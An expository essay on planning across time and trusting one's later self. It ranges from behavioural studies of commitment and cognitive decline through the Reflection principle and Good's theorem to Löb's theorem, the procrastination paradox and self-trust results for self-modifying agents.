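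In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Carrera, Royer, Stehr and colleagues report an experiment with 1,248 gym members. Many accepted contracts that penalised them for going too rarely and offered no financial gain, and these contracts increased attendance. But about half of the people who accepted such a contract also accepted one that penalised them for going too often, and it is hard to see how someone could need both. Carrera and colleagues attribute much of the demand to confusion about what the contracts were worth. They also found little connection between accepting a contract and present bias, whether actual or perceived.

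When Carrera and colleagues gave people information that made them more aware of their bias, demand for the contracts fell. This fits John's results, though it seems odd if commitment is a sign of self-knowledge. Someone who realises that they will often miss the target even with a penalty has good reason to refuse the contract.

These findings also affect decisions about whether to bind a later self. Suppose the translator's later self will rush the novel with probability 0.4 and improve on it with probability 0.1. By the inequality given earlier, binding that self is worth up to 2.8. If the translator thinks the chance of rushing is only 0.1, she will give up no more than 0.4 to bind her later self. If she knows the true chance but misjudges how a penalty will affect her later self, she may accept one that doesn't help.

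### Failing to notice a decline

Competence can rise and fall over a lifetime. Agarwal, Driscoll, Gabaix and colleagues (2009), in *The Age of Reason*, examined ten kinds of credit transaction for mistakes such as paying avoidable fees and interest. Middle-aged borrowers made the fewest, and performance peaked at around age 53.

One mistake was to transfer debt to a new credit card and then make purchases with it. These cards charged a low rate on transferred debt but a high rate on new purchases, and payments went towards the low-rate debt first. Borrowers therefore did best to transfer their debt and buy nothing with the new card. Middle-aged borrowers were the most likely to work this out.

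The study compared people of different ages at the same time, so some of the pattern may reflect differences between generations. Older people who still borrow may also be unusual for their age. The results can't be used to predict when a particular person's ability will peak, but they suggest that a planner shouldn't expect it to change in the same direction for life. A 30-year-old who assumed no change would be too pessimistic about handling credit at 50, and a 55-year-old would be too optimistic about handling it at 80.

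Older people tend to underestimate their cognitive decline even after it has happened, which makes foreseeing it more important. *Are Older People Aware of Their Cognitive Decline?* (Mazzonna and Peracchi, 2024) found this by using a long-running survey of older Americans to compare people's own judgments of how their memory had changed with changes in their test scores. People who had declined severely without realising it were more likely to lose wealth than those who were aware of a severe decline or hadn't had one.

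These losses were mainly in financial assets and fell mostly on wealthier people who had been active in the stock market. Mazzonna and Peracchi take this as evidence of bad investment decisions rather than planned spending in retirement. But the study is observational, so something else that accompanies unnoticed decline, such as a particular illness, might explain some of the losses.

Someone who plans to manage their own money for as long as they can, and then hand it over to someone reliable, has to notice when their abilities decline. Ameriks, Caplin, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Decline, Limited Awareness, Imperfect Agency, and Financial Well-Being*, asked older Americans with savings when they would want to give up control. The respondents foresaw a substantial risk of handing over at the wrong time, especially of doing so too late because they hadn't noticed their decline.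 The questions were about hypothetical situations, so the answers don't show how many people act on this worry.

The translator would face the same problem if she wanted a colleague to take over the novel when her abilities failed. Suppose there is an even chance that they will fail halfway through, in which case she will rush the rest unless she hands it over. The colleague's version would be worth 8. If she notices the failure with probability r, planning to hand over when she notices is worth

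1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × [8r + 2(1 − r)] = 6 + 3r.

Agreeing now to hand over halfway, whatever happens, is worth 8. Waiting is therefore better only if r is above 2/3. If her ability lasts, a fixed date wastes it, but the date doesn't depend on a judgment she may no longer be able to make.

There is much less evidence on how well people foresee gains in ability. Molouki and colleagues gave the graduating students two general-knowledge quizzes four months apart. Students whose scores fell had made larger errors in predicting the change than those whose scores rose. But each quiz had only ten questions, so a change of a point or two could easily be luck.

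### Between naive and sophisticated planning

Neither the naive model nor the sophisticated one describes these people well. A naive planner would never pay for commitment, and a sophisticated one would not choose penalties that usually fail. Models of partial awareness fit better, but even a lot of awareness may not change what someone does. Carrera and colleagues estimated that the gym members had an average β of about 0.55 but believed it was about 0.84. In the earlier example of the report and the four films, someone with these values would miss the best film, just as an entirely naive person would.

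A single measure of self-knowledge would also hide differences between kinds of change. The office workers allowed for most of the effect of hunger, which they experience every day, while the older Americans often missed a decline they had never been through. A planner can sometimes make up for a poor forecast with records. Someone choosing a gym contract can look at how often they went last year, and a 30-year-old can ask 40-year-olds how much they have changed. This works less well if the change is unlike anything in the record.

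These experiments don't test what an ideal planner should do, since such a planner is assumed to have accurate forecasts. They also can't show how accurate an artificial agent's forecasts of itself would be. The errors come from people's hunger, memories and wish to think well of themselves, and an artificial agent might forecast its own behaviour in an entirely different way.

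## When to defer to a later self's beliefs

A later self may know more than the present self, although most of the later selves described so far have been worse guides because they were tired, tempted or forgetful. If the translator could find out today what she will believe next month, she would often do well to believe it now. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle of this kind, called Reflection, in "Belief and the Will" (1984).

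### Reflection and the bets behind it

Suppose the narrator of the translator's novel makes a remark that the author may have meant sincerely or ironically. The translator thinks the two readings equally likely. Tomorrow she will ask an expert on the author, who answers such questions correctly 80% of the time. Her credence that the remark is ironic will then be 0.8 if the expert says it is ironic and 0.2 if the expert says it is sincere.

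Reflection requires that

P₀(A | P₁(A) = x) = x

Here A is any claim, P₀ gives the agent's present degrees of belief and P₁ gives her later ones. On the supposition that she will be 0.8 confident tomorrow that the remark is ironic, the translator should be 0.8 confident now. It follows that her present degree of belief should equal the average of her possible later ones, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. She thinks she is equally likely to end up at 0.8 or 0.2, so she should now be at 0.5, as she is. An agent who obeys Reflection can expect to change her mind, but she can't expect to become more confident in a claim on average.

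Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent considers fair when she makes them but that together guarantee a loss. Briggs (2009) gives the general method in *Distorted Reflection*. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that she will later believe A to degree 0.9, but thinks that A would then have a probability of only 0.5. Today she sells a bookmaker a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if A is true, and they agree to cancel the sale if her later degree of belief isn't 0.9. She also bets 20 cents at even odds that it will be 0.9. If it isn't, she loses the 20 cents. If it is, she wins 20 cents, but she then buys the ticket back for 90 cents, which she now considers a fair price, and so loses 40 cents on the ticket and 20 cents overall.

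### Why an ideal learner obeys the principle

Reflection also follows from assumptions about how the agent will learn. Suppose she will learn exactly one of several pieces of evidence, B₁ to Bₙ, which exclude each other and cover every possibility. She is certain that whatever she learns will be true, that she will conditionalise on it and that she will forget nothing. If she learns B, her later degree of belief in A will therefore be P₀(A | B). It will equal x exactly when she learns a B for which P₀(A | B) = x. Summing over only those pieces of evidence,

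P₀(A | P₁(A) = x) = Σ P₀(A | B) · P₀(B) / Σ P₀(B) = Σ x · P₀(B) / Σ P₀(B) = x

The derivation assumes that she learns only truths, so the probability that she will learn B equals the probability that B is true. It also assumes that she conditionalises and forgets nothing, so her later belief is the one that her present beliefs support, given B. Briggs adds that she must know her own present degrees of belief and be certain that conditionalising is the right way to revise them.

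The derivation requires the agent to be certain of all this in advance. It fails if she suspects that she won't conditionalise perfectly, even if she will. It also doesn't cover a later self who has only thought for longer, because it assumes the agent already sees everything that follows from her evidence.

### Drugs, dinners and Shangri-La

Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would temporarily be unable to think properly. In David Christensen's (1991) example, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. By Reflection, someone who knows this and is certain they will take the drug should already be 99% confident that they can fly, even though taking it is no evidence that they can.

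Forgetting causes the same trouble without any error of judgment. In an example by William Talbott (1991), a person is eating spaghetti and knows that they will eventually forget this dinner. They will remember only that about 10% of their dinners are spaghetti. Reflection would require them to be 10% confident that they are eating spaghetti, even with the plate in front of them.

Frank Arntzenius (2003) devised a case where a traveller loses confidence about his route even though his own memory works perfectly. Monks toss a fair coin to decide how he will travel to Shangri-La. If it lands heads, he goes through the mountains. If it lands tails, he goes by sea, and when he arrives the monks replace his memories of the sea with memories of mountains. On the mountain path, he can see where he is, but once he arrives he will be only 50% confident that he came that way, because he would have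 the same memories if he had come by sea. Like the absent-minded driver, he loses track of his position although nobody has misled him. He would be foolish to adopt his later doubt while he can still see the mountains.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) amends the principle to deal with lost information. Someone who defers completely to an adviser's judgment, but has evidence the adviser lacks, should believe what they expect the adviser would believe with that evidence. The later diner would be confident about the spaghetti if they had today's view of the plate, and the traveller in Shangri-La would be certain of his route if he had his earlier view of the path. The amendment doesn't help with LSQ, because it still relies on the later self's judgment, which the drug damages.

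It can also be unclear whether a change is damage. Briggs imagines an agnostic considering a doctorate at "William James University", where all the professors think that belief is a matter of choice. The agnostic expects to leave 90% confident that God exists. If they think the university would ruin their standards of evidence, they have no reason to defer to their later self. If they think it would teach them to notice evidence they now miss, they should already be 90% confident. If they expect some of each, they should defer only in part.

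Some uncomfortable results of Reflection don't count against it. In Briggs's version of a case by Luc Bovens (1995), a scientist at a small-town university thinks she has made a great discovery, but she knows that most such scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, with good reason. Briggs thinks she should lower her confidence now, even though the contrary evidence hasn't arrived, provided that she expects the later evidence to be sound and expects to respond to it properly. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that her confidence will fall to 0.01 and a 10% chance that it will rise to 0.99, her confidence should now be about 0.11.

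### Correcting for expected distortion

Briggs proposes two replacements for Reflection. Qualified Reflection keeps the original formula but applies it only to agents who are certain that they will conditionalise on true evidence. Since hardly anyone is certain of that, Distorted Reflection adds a correction for everybody else:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = x) = x − Dₓ

Dₓ = Σ [x − P₀(A | B and P₁(A) = x)] · P₀(B | P₁(A) = x)

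The sum runs over every piece of evidence the agent might have when her later degree of belief is x. The term in square brackets is the amount by which x exceeds what her present beliefs would support in that situation. Dₓ is the average excess, which is positive if she expects to be overconfident in A and negative if she expects to be underconfident.

Briggs works out the correction for an example by Patrick Maher (1992). A magician called Persi will report how a fair coin landed. His listener is 90% sure that Persi knows the result, and thinks Persi will guess if he doesn't know. Persi is so eloquent that the listener will be certain of whatever he reports. When Persi reports heads, he is right with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.95, so the listener's later certainty is too high by D₁ = 0.05. Conditional on later being certain of heads, the listener should now be 95% confident of heads.

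The answer doesn't change if Persi talks faster when he is guessing and the listener will fail to take this into account. Certainty will then be justified after nine in ten reports of heads, but the listener should be only 50% confident after the other one in ten. The listener's confidence will still be too high by an average of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

The correction can be much larger. In one version of the LSQ case, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a divine revelation that would justify 99% confidence in being able to fly. Without the revelation, only 0.1% confidence is justified. The drug makes people falsely believe that the revelation has happened. If someone thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that they will take the drug, learning that they will be 99% confident should raise their present confidence to only about 1.1%. If they think taking the drug is as unlikely as the revelation, their confidence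 should rise to about 50%.

Errors can also cancel out. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock (1994) described "Rational Joe", who knows that he sometimes misjudges evidence but expects to overrate it by as much as he underrates it. His average error is zero, so he should follow the original principle. Briggs warns that this may be just luck. Someone who has no idea which way their later judgment will err may arrive at the same average as someone with good reason to trust it.

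Distorted Reflection holds for any agent with coherent degrees of belief, but only because Dₓ is by definition the gap between x and the probability the agent is trying to find. Briggs compares the formula to Bayes's theorem, which is useful because it lets us calculate a difficult probability from easier ones. The listener can work out the correction because they know how often Persi guesses. An older person who suspects their judgment will decline, but has no idea how much, can't get the size of the correction from the formula.

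If all this is right, the Dutch book argument must prove less than van Fraassen thought. Christensen argues that bets made at different times reveal only a conflict between beliefs held at different times, which is no worse than a disagreement between two people. Supporters of time-slice rationality can agree, since they think a later self, like a stranger, deserves deference only if it qualifies as an expert. Briggs objects that nobody could plan or draw inferences without some coherence over time, and so wants to keep the similar Dutch book argument for conditionalisation.

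Her solution separates incoherence from self-doubt. An agent who fails to conditionalise makes bets that would lose however things turned out. An agent who violates Reflection also makes bets that are sure to lose, but only because of what she actually believes, and the same bets could have made a gain if her later beliefs had been different. The second agent's loss shows that she suspects herself of future incoherence, and this suspicion is justified if she is about to be given LSQ. Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, goes further and argues that an agent who conditionalises but violates Reflection faces no sure loss at all, unless we add assumptions about her infallibility.

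### Free information

The translator has to translate the narrator's remark as well as form a belief about it. She can settle on a reading today, or ask the expert and leave the decision to her later self. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility. Suppose an agent can either act now or first learn the result e of an inquiry. EU(a | e) is the expected utility of act a given e.

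Acting now: max over a of Σ P(e) · EU(a | e)

Learning first: Σ P(e) · max over a of EU(a | e)

An agent who acts now must choose a single act for all the possible results, but if she learns the result first, she can choose the best act for it. No single act can do better than the best one for any result, so learning first is worth at least as much as acting now. It is worth more if some possible result would make her current choice a mistake.

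Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Frank Ramsey had set out the idea before Good in an unpublished note, and that Hosiasson anticipated it in a 1931 article. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to uncertain evidence. If the translator hears the expert over a bad telephone line and only thinks she heard "ironic", listening still can't lower her expected utility, as long as she revises her beliefs by the appropriate rule.

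Information can have drawbacks even when there is no fee for it, and "free" has to exclude those too. Learning who committed the murder in a detective novel may spoil the pleasure of reading it, and some inquiries change the thing they are meant to discover. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion, as people usually state it, "clearly false" and looks for the fault in the proof's assumptions.

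One of these presuppositions is an ideal later self. After the result arrives, somebody has to carry out the maximisation in the second formula. Like the standard recursion, the proof assumes that this person shares the present self's utility function, conditionalises on the result and makes no mistakes. If the later self instead follows some policy π, learning first is worth

Σ P(e) · EU(π(e) | e)

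This is the value W from the start of the report, and it can be lower than the value of acting now.

### An 80% test and an unreliable later self

Suppose the right translation of the remark is worth 1 to the translator and the wrong one 0. If she decides today, she has an even chance of being right, so either reading is worth 0.5. If she asks the expert and follows the answer, she has an 80% chance of being right, so asking is worth 0.8.

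Now suppose that, with probability m, her later self will do the opposite of what the expert recommends. Perhaps she will confuse her notes, or argue herself out of the answer late at night. She will then be right only when the expert is wrong, so asking is worth

0.8(1 − m) + 0.2m = 0.8 − 0.6m.

| m | Ask and leave the choice open | Fix the reading today | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Ask |
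| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.50 | Ask |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Equal |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.50 | Fix |

When m is above 1/2, she should choose a reading today and make sure she can't reopen the question, even though the expert charges nothing and is usually right. A more accurate expert wouldn't change this threshold, because greater accuracy raises the value of following the advice and lowers the value of defying it by the same amount.

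The threshold falls if the translator already has a good idea of the answer. If she is 70% confident that the remark is ironic, fixing that reading today is worth 0.7, and asking is better only if m is below 1/6. The threshold was also low, about 0.045, in the earlier case of the publisher that might go bankrupt, because the choice she could make in advance was nearly as good as an informed one.

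The kind of mistake matters too, because a later self who sometimes ignores the expert and tosses a coin is much less dangerous than one who sometimes does the opposite of what the expert advises. If she tosses the coin with probability m, asking is worth 0.8 − 0.3m, which never falls below 0.5. Starting from equal probabilities, the translator would therefore lose nothing by asking, even if her later self always tossed the coin.

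Overconfidence may do no harm if it doesn't change what the later self does. Suppose the later self will be 95% confident in whatever the expert says, when only 80% is justified. She will still choose the reading the expert recommends and be right 80% of the time. But suppose the translator can also print both readings with a footnote, which is worth 0.85 for certain. A later self with accurate beliefs would use the footnote, because 0.85 is more than 0.8. An overconfident one would choose the expert's reading, expecting 0.95 but getting 0.8 on average. Asking the expert would then leave the translator 0.05 worse off than using the footnote today.

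If she relied on the original Reflection principle, she would defer to her later confidence of 0.95 and expect to gain 0.1 over the footnote by asking the expert. With Briggs's correction of 0.15, she would see that the expert's advice can't improve on the footnote.

She may be able to ask the expert and still decide today, by instructing her editor to print whichever reading the expert supports. She then gets 0.8 however unreliable she becomes. When m is 0.3, this is worth up to 0.18 more to her than leaving herself free to choose later. Asking might also be worthwhile just to know the answer. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, treats this epistemic value separately from the practical value that Good's theorem concerns.

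### Whether the same holds for desires

A later self's desires also reflect what she has learned, so there might be a Reflection principle for desires. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, starts from Edith Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien" and suggests that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. He calls his version of this maxim Desire Reflection. It has the same form as the principle for beliefs:

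D₀(A | D₁(A) = x) = x

D₀(A) is how desirable A is to the agent now, and D₁(A) is how desirable it will be to her later.

The translator satisfies this when only news will change her mind. In the bankruptcy example, she now values Careful at 10, which is the probability-weighted average of what it may be worth to her after the news. *Desire Reflection* sketches a general proof that the principle for desires follows from the one for beliefs, if later desires change only as a rational response to new information. If the agent knows that A will be worth x to her, she knows that she will learn something that makes A worth x by her present desires. Since she trusts her later self to learn only truths, A should already be worth x to her.

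Arntzenius uses the principle to criticise evidential decision theory, which values an act by what it would be evidence of, and argues that causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would cause, satisfies the principle. Newcomb's problem shows how evidential decision theory violates it. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if the prediction was that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The agent may also take an open box containing $1,000. Taking only the closed box is evidence that it is full, so an evidential decision theorist takes only that one. But she knows that, whatever she later learned was in it, she would wish she had taken both.

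"Desire Reflection" questions the criticism. The formula above does hold in this case. If the closed box alone will later be worth $1 million to the agent, it must be full, so it is worth $1 million to her now. The regret appears when she averages over what she may find, because each choice she considers changes how likely she thinks the box is to be full.

None of this gives the translator a reason to adopt her future tastes now. *No Regrets* clarifies in a note that Desire Reflection doesn't forbid foreseeable changes of taste. Even if she will later prefer free evenings to a careful translation, it doesn't follow that she should prefer them today. Applying the formula to her tastes would be like believing in advance what LSQ will make one believe.

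Deferring to a later self's beliefs is easier to justify than deferring to its preferences, because both selves want their beliefs to be true. If a translator asks an expert what an author meant by a remark, the question has a right answer, and the translator can check how often the expert has been right before. Two selves with different tastes may have no such common standard. The later self may know everything the earlier one does and more, yet have no fact that shows free evenings are better than a good book.

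Some changes in desire do come partly from learning. Halfway through, the translator may find that the novel is worse than she thought, and care less about translating it well. Suppose she thinks that, if she comes to value Careful at only 3, there is a 60% chance that she will have learned this about the book and a 40% chance that she will just be tired of it. In the second case, Careful is still worth 10 by her present standards. Given that her later value will be 3, her present one should be 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.8. This resembles Briggs's correction for beliefs, but the 60% is harder to defend. To estimate it, the translator has to decide which changes in desire count as learning, as the agnostic had to decide about William James University.

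Good's theorem does not apply here either, since it requires both selves to have the same utility function. Suppose the later translator has come to prefer printing whichever reading the author didn't intend. She conditionalises on the expert's answer and chooses the reading the expert rejects. By the present translator's utility function, asking is worth 0.2, and it would be worth nothing if the expert were always right.

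## Trusting a later self that reasons better

In the case of the ironic remark, the translator knows what her later self will do with each answer the expert might give. She can't know this about a later self who reasons better than she does. Suppose a chapter near the end of the novel depends on a pun that she can't yet translate, and she will have another year of practice before she reaches it. To solve the decision tree backwards, she would have to work out which translation her later self will choose. If she could work that out, she could write the translation down today and wouldn't need the year of practice.

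*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) makes the same point about self-improving machines. If a machine could check what its improved version would do in every situation, the improved version wouldn't be any smarter. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle in 2013, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict anything smarter than themselves.

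An agent therefore has to judge a more capable later self by general facts about how that self reasons. Fallenstein and Soares (2015) named this kind of judgment in *Vingean Reflection*. The *Vingean reflection* entry in Arbital, an online reference work, illustrates it with Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers didn't know what moves it would make, but they knew how it searched for moves, so they had good reason to believe it would try to win and would be good at it. Similarly, a player who decides to think for another minute can't know what she will think, but she expects her thoughts to be aimed at winning.

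Most planning involves some trust in a later self that reasons better. *Robust Delegation*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of someone who plans a driving route through a new city but leaves the details for later. Standard decision theory has trouble describing even this case, because it assumes that agents are logically omniscient, meaning they know everything that follows from what they know. If such an agent knows that its later self will choose rationally, it can already work out what that self will choose.

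*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the problem as part of robust delegation, the task of getting a more capable successor to pursue the original agent's goals. The successor may be the same agent after it has learned or rewritten itself, or a new agent it has built. The original agent may be unable to state its goals exactly, and the successor may find those goals confused, as an adult might when trying to help a toddler.

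### An agent that acts only on proofs

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies an agent that is very cautious about its successors. The agent has a default action for every observation, and it has a component called the suggester, which it doesn't fully trust, that looks for something better. If the suggester supplies a valid proof that its proposal has at least as much expected utility as the default, the agent follows the proposal. Otherwise, it takes the default.

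One possible proposal is that the agent rewrite itself. Suppose the new version would have a better suggester but the same design and the same system of proof, T. The agent could try to justify the rewrite as follows:

1. The new version's default actions would do at least as well as the old default.
2. The new version will always either take its default action or take an action that it has proved to be at least as good.
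3. Whatever the new version proves is true.
4. The new version will therefore do at least as well as the old default.

The agent may be able to establish step 1 from its model of the world and step 2 by reading the new version's code. The argument is Vingean because it covers every action the new version might take without predicting which one it will take. But the agent accepts only what it can prove in T, so it also has to prove step 3 in T.

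### Löb's theorem

Let □φ be the statement that T proves φ. Step 3 then requires T to prove □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ is true") for every claim φ about how good an action is. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this is impossible for any reliable system that includes basic arithmetic:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". T can therefore prove that its proof of φ would be trustworthy only if it can prove φ anyway.

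The theorem depends on three facts about T. If T proves a statement, it also proves that it proves it. T can prove that this holds in general. And T can prove that whatever follows from provable statements by ordinary inference is itself provable. Logicians can also construct a sentence ψ that refers to its own provability, so that T proves ψ to be equivalent to □ψ → φ. The proof then has four steps:

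1. If T proves ψ, it proves □ψ → φ, and it also proves □ψ, so it proves φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T ⊢ □ψ → □φ.
2. By assumption, T ⊢ □φ → φ. Combining this with step 1 gives T ⊢ □ψ → φ.
3. That statement is equivalent to ψ, so T ⊢ ψ.
4. T therefore proves □ψ as well, and from step 2 it follows that T ⊢ φ.

If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that T is consistent. A consistent T can't prove 0 = 1, so it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

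For the cautious agent, φ might be the claim that a given action would be at least as good as the new version's default. If T proved □φ → φ for every action, it would also prove that every action was at least as good as the default. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, the default would then be the worst possible policy. A reliable T can't prove this when it is false, so the agent can't complete the argument for the rewrite. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

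The agent couldn't use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself, so the obstacle doesn't come from the successor's greater ability. The difficulty also extends beyond systems of mathematical proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning, and offers two weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency.

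### Successors with weaker systems

The agent can get around the obstacle if its successor uses a weaker system of proof. Let T₀ be ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can then trust whatever a successor using T₆ proves and approve the rewrite.

But the T₆ agent can only approve a successor that uses T₅, and after seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand rewrites, but the agent would have to choose the number in advance. Each successor could prove less than the one before, even if it were much better at finding proofs.

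The Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove the change is worthwhile, runs into the same obstacle. To justify a rewrite, it must also prove that rewriting is better than continuing unchanged, and Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it can't prove any change is strictly better. The program can't rule out that its present proof system is inconsistent, and an inconsistent system can prove anything. If it continued unchanged, it might therefore prove that some policy was good and adopt it, and by luck that policy might be the best of all.

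### The procrastination paradox

An agent given an axiom that its successors reason correctly may never achieve its goal. Fallenstein and Soares show this with an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, at any time. At each step, it can press the button or wait, in which case it will face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed later still. The button gets pressed either way, so the agent concludes that there is no harm in waiting. Every later self reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

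The button agent correctly predicts that its later selves will reason as it does, and it has no present bias, unlike the naive planner who keeps putting off a report. It errs by accepting its later selves' conclusions when each conclusion depends on the next one and nothing justifies the series as a whole.

A deadline would solve the problem. At the last step, the agent would have no later self to rely on, so it would press the button, and earlier selves could safely count on this. An agent that uses ZFC and has no special axiom also presses the button, because it can't prove that its later self will. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as the solution to the paradox in ZFC, and warn that any remedy for the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

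The danger remains even if each step uses a different system of proof. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem that if each system in an endless series proves that the next one is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, then all of the systems can be true only of "nonstandard" numbers. These include extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones (1, 2, 3 and so on). Such a system may be consistent and still prove that somebody presses the button at some step, although nobody presses it at any ordinary step.

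### Trusting only some conclusions

The theorem applies to systems that each trust everything the next one proves. Fallenstein found an endless series of sound systems in which each trusts the next only about statements of the form "for every time t, such-and-such holds", where a computer can check each case. One example is "for every time t, the machine has not destroyed the world up to t", provided that a computer can simulate the environment. An agent that uses these systems can approve any number of rewrites without its systems becoming weaker.

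The claim that somebody will press the button at some time doesn't have this form. If it is false, no finite wait will show that. The series therefore lets an agent trust that its successors will never do something, but not that they will eventually do something.

Fallenstein and Soares extend the result to agents that discount later utility, so that the total utility after a distant enough date is very small. The agent can compare two actions by adding up their utility to some date and allowing for the most that could come afterwards. Each comparison is a finite calculation, and the claim that one action is at least as good as another is a claim about the comparisons for every date.

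Discounting also gives the button agent a reason to act. If pressing the button is worth 1 now and 10% less with each step of delay, waiting can't be worth more than 0.9, so the agent presses it immediately. But this changes the agent's goal, since originally it didn't care when somebody pressed the button.

Another way to avoid the obstacle is to let the successor think but not act. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) observes that approving one judgment is easier than approving every judgment a successor might make. It suggests letting a machine rewrite only some parts of its own code. The machine could then benefit from better reasoning without handing over all its decisions, although the restriction limits how far it can improve.

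Löb's theorem can even help agents trust each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) discusses DupocBot, a program that reads another program's code and cooperates if it finds a proof, within a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate. If DupocBot meets a copy of itself and there is a short enough proof that they will cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then guarantees that such a proof exists if the limit is high enough. The reasoning is sound here because DupocBot cooperates when it finds the proof, while the button agent uses a proof to justify doing nothing.

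### Self-trust in logical induction

An agent that uses probabilities need not be certain that its successor is right. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) cite Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. But the procrastination paradox can still arise. Fallenstein and Soares report that it occurs in almost the same form in an early system by Paul Christiano and colleagues.

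The forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives another example. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. Each agent in an endless sequence must press a button if the oracle gives a probability below 1 that a later agent will press it. Otherwise, the agent may press it or not. The oracle can consistently give a probability of 1 at every step while nobody presses the button. No agent discovers an error, because there is always another agent to come.

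Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before it is known whether they are true. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market and adjusts them so that no trader whose strategy can be computed efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This resembles the Dutch book test for degrees of belief but allows for reasoners who haven't yet worked out all the consequences of what they know.

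Garrabrant and colleagues proved a self-trust theorem for such a reasoner. In simplified form, if Pₙ gives its probabilities at stage n and Pₘ gives them at a later stage m, then

Pₙ(φ | Pₘ(φ) > p) ≥ p − εₙ

where εₙ approaches zero as n increases. Suppose the reasoner now gives a 10% probability that some enormous number is prime, and will have time to test it later. On the supposition that it will later be more than 99% confident that the number is prime, it should already be about 99% confident. It doesn't need to know how the test will come out. The result is close to the Reflection principle, but here it follows from how the reasoner forms its beliefs.

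The exact theorem uses a gradual threshold instead of "greater than p". This avoids problems with self-referential claims such as "my probability for this claim will be below one half", which would otherwise become false whenever the reasoner became confident of them. The theorem applies only in the long run. As Demski and colleagues note, a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so εₙ might still be large when the agent faces an important decision.

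The theorem also concerns beliefs rather than actions. The translator may have good reason to trust what her later self will believe about a pun but still doubt that her later self will make the effort to translate it well. Demski and colleagues report that earlier work on adding a decision procedure to logical induction did not lead to a theorem about trusting later choices.

### Trusting later choices

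*Robust Delegation* notes that results on Vingean reflection had covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any action that is good enough. "Understanding Trust" considers agents that maximise expected utility. It says an agent trusts its later self if, when able to interfere, it would not prefer to change how that self will act. A feature of an agent "tiles" if earlier selves trust later ones to keep it.

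Many features of agents don't tile. *Robust Delegation* gives the example of an agent that avoids extreme actions by choosing at random from the best few actions in a trusted set. Such an agent has no particular reason to make its successor choose the same way.

Demski and colleagues study updateless decision theory, which the programmer Wei Dai proposed. An agent that follows it does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. After tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that considers only its present situation refuses to pay after heads. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss the policy of paying had an expected value of $45. Its decision rule thus leads it to act as a resolute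 planner does by keeping to a plan.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy at the start. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, as long as the world responds only to what it does and not to how it thinks, because for any policy that involves rewriting, another leads to the same behaviour without it. But this isn't very informative about trust, because the agent settles everything in a single calculation and leaves its later selves nothing to decide.

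Another version chooses one action at a time, which lets a later self reason. But such an agent, like the translator with her two spelling systems, can get stuck in a worse plan because it expects its other choices to follow that plan.

Demski and colleagues therefore assume that such coordination problems don't arise. Their argument compares forcing a later action with leaving the later self free:

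1. Forcing an action is worth the same as knowing that the later self will take it anyway.
2. This can't be worth more than the best combination of a present action and a later one.
3. Leaving the later self to find its part of that combination is worth at least as much as the combination itself.
4. The later self's normal way of choosing will lead it to that part, so the agent gains nothing by forcing its choice.

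The agent needs to know how its later self chooses but not what it will choose. For instance, the translator doesn't need to have thought of the best translation of the pun to see that imposing one today can't improve on it.

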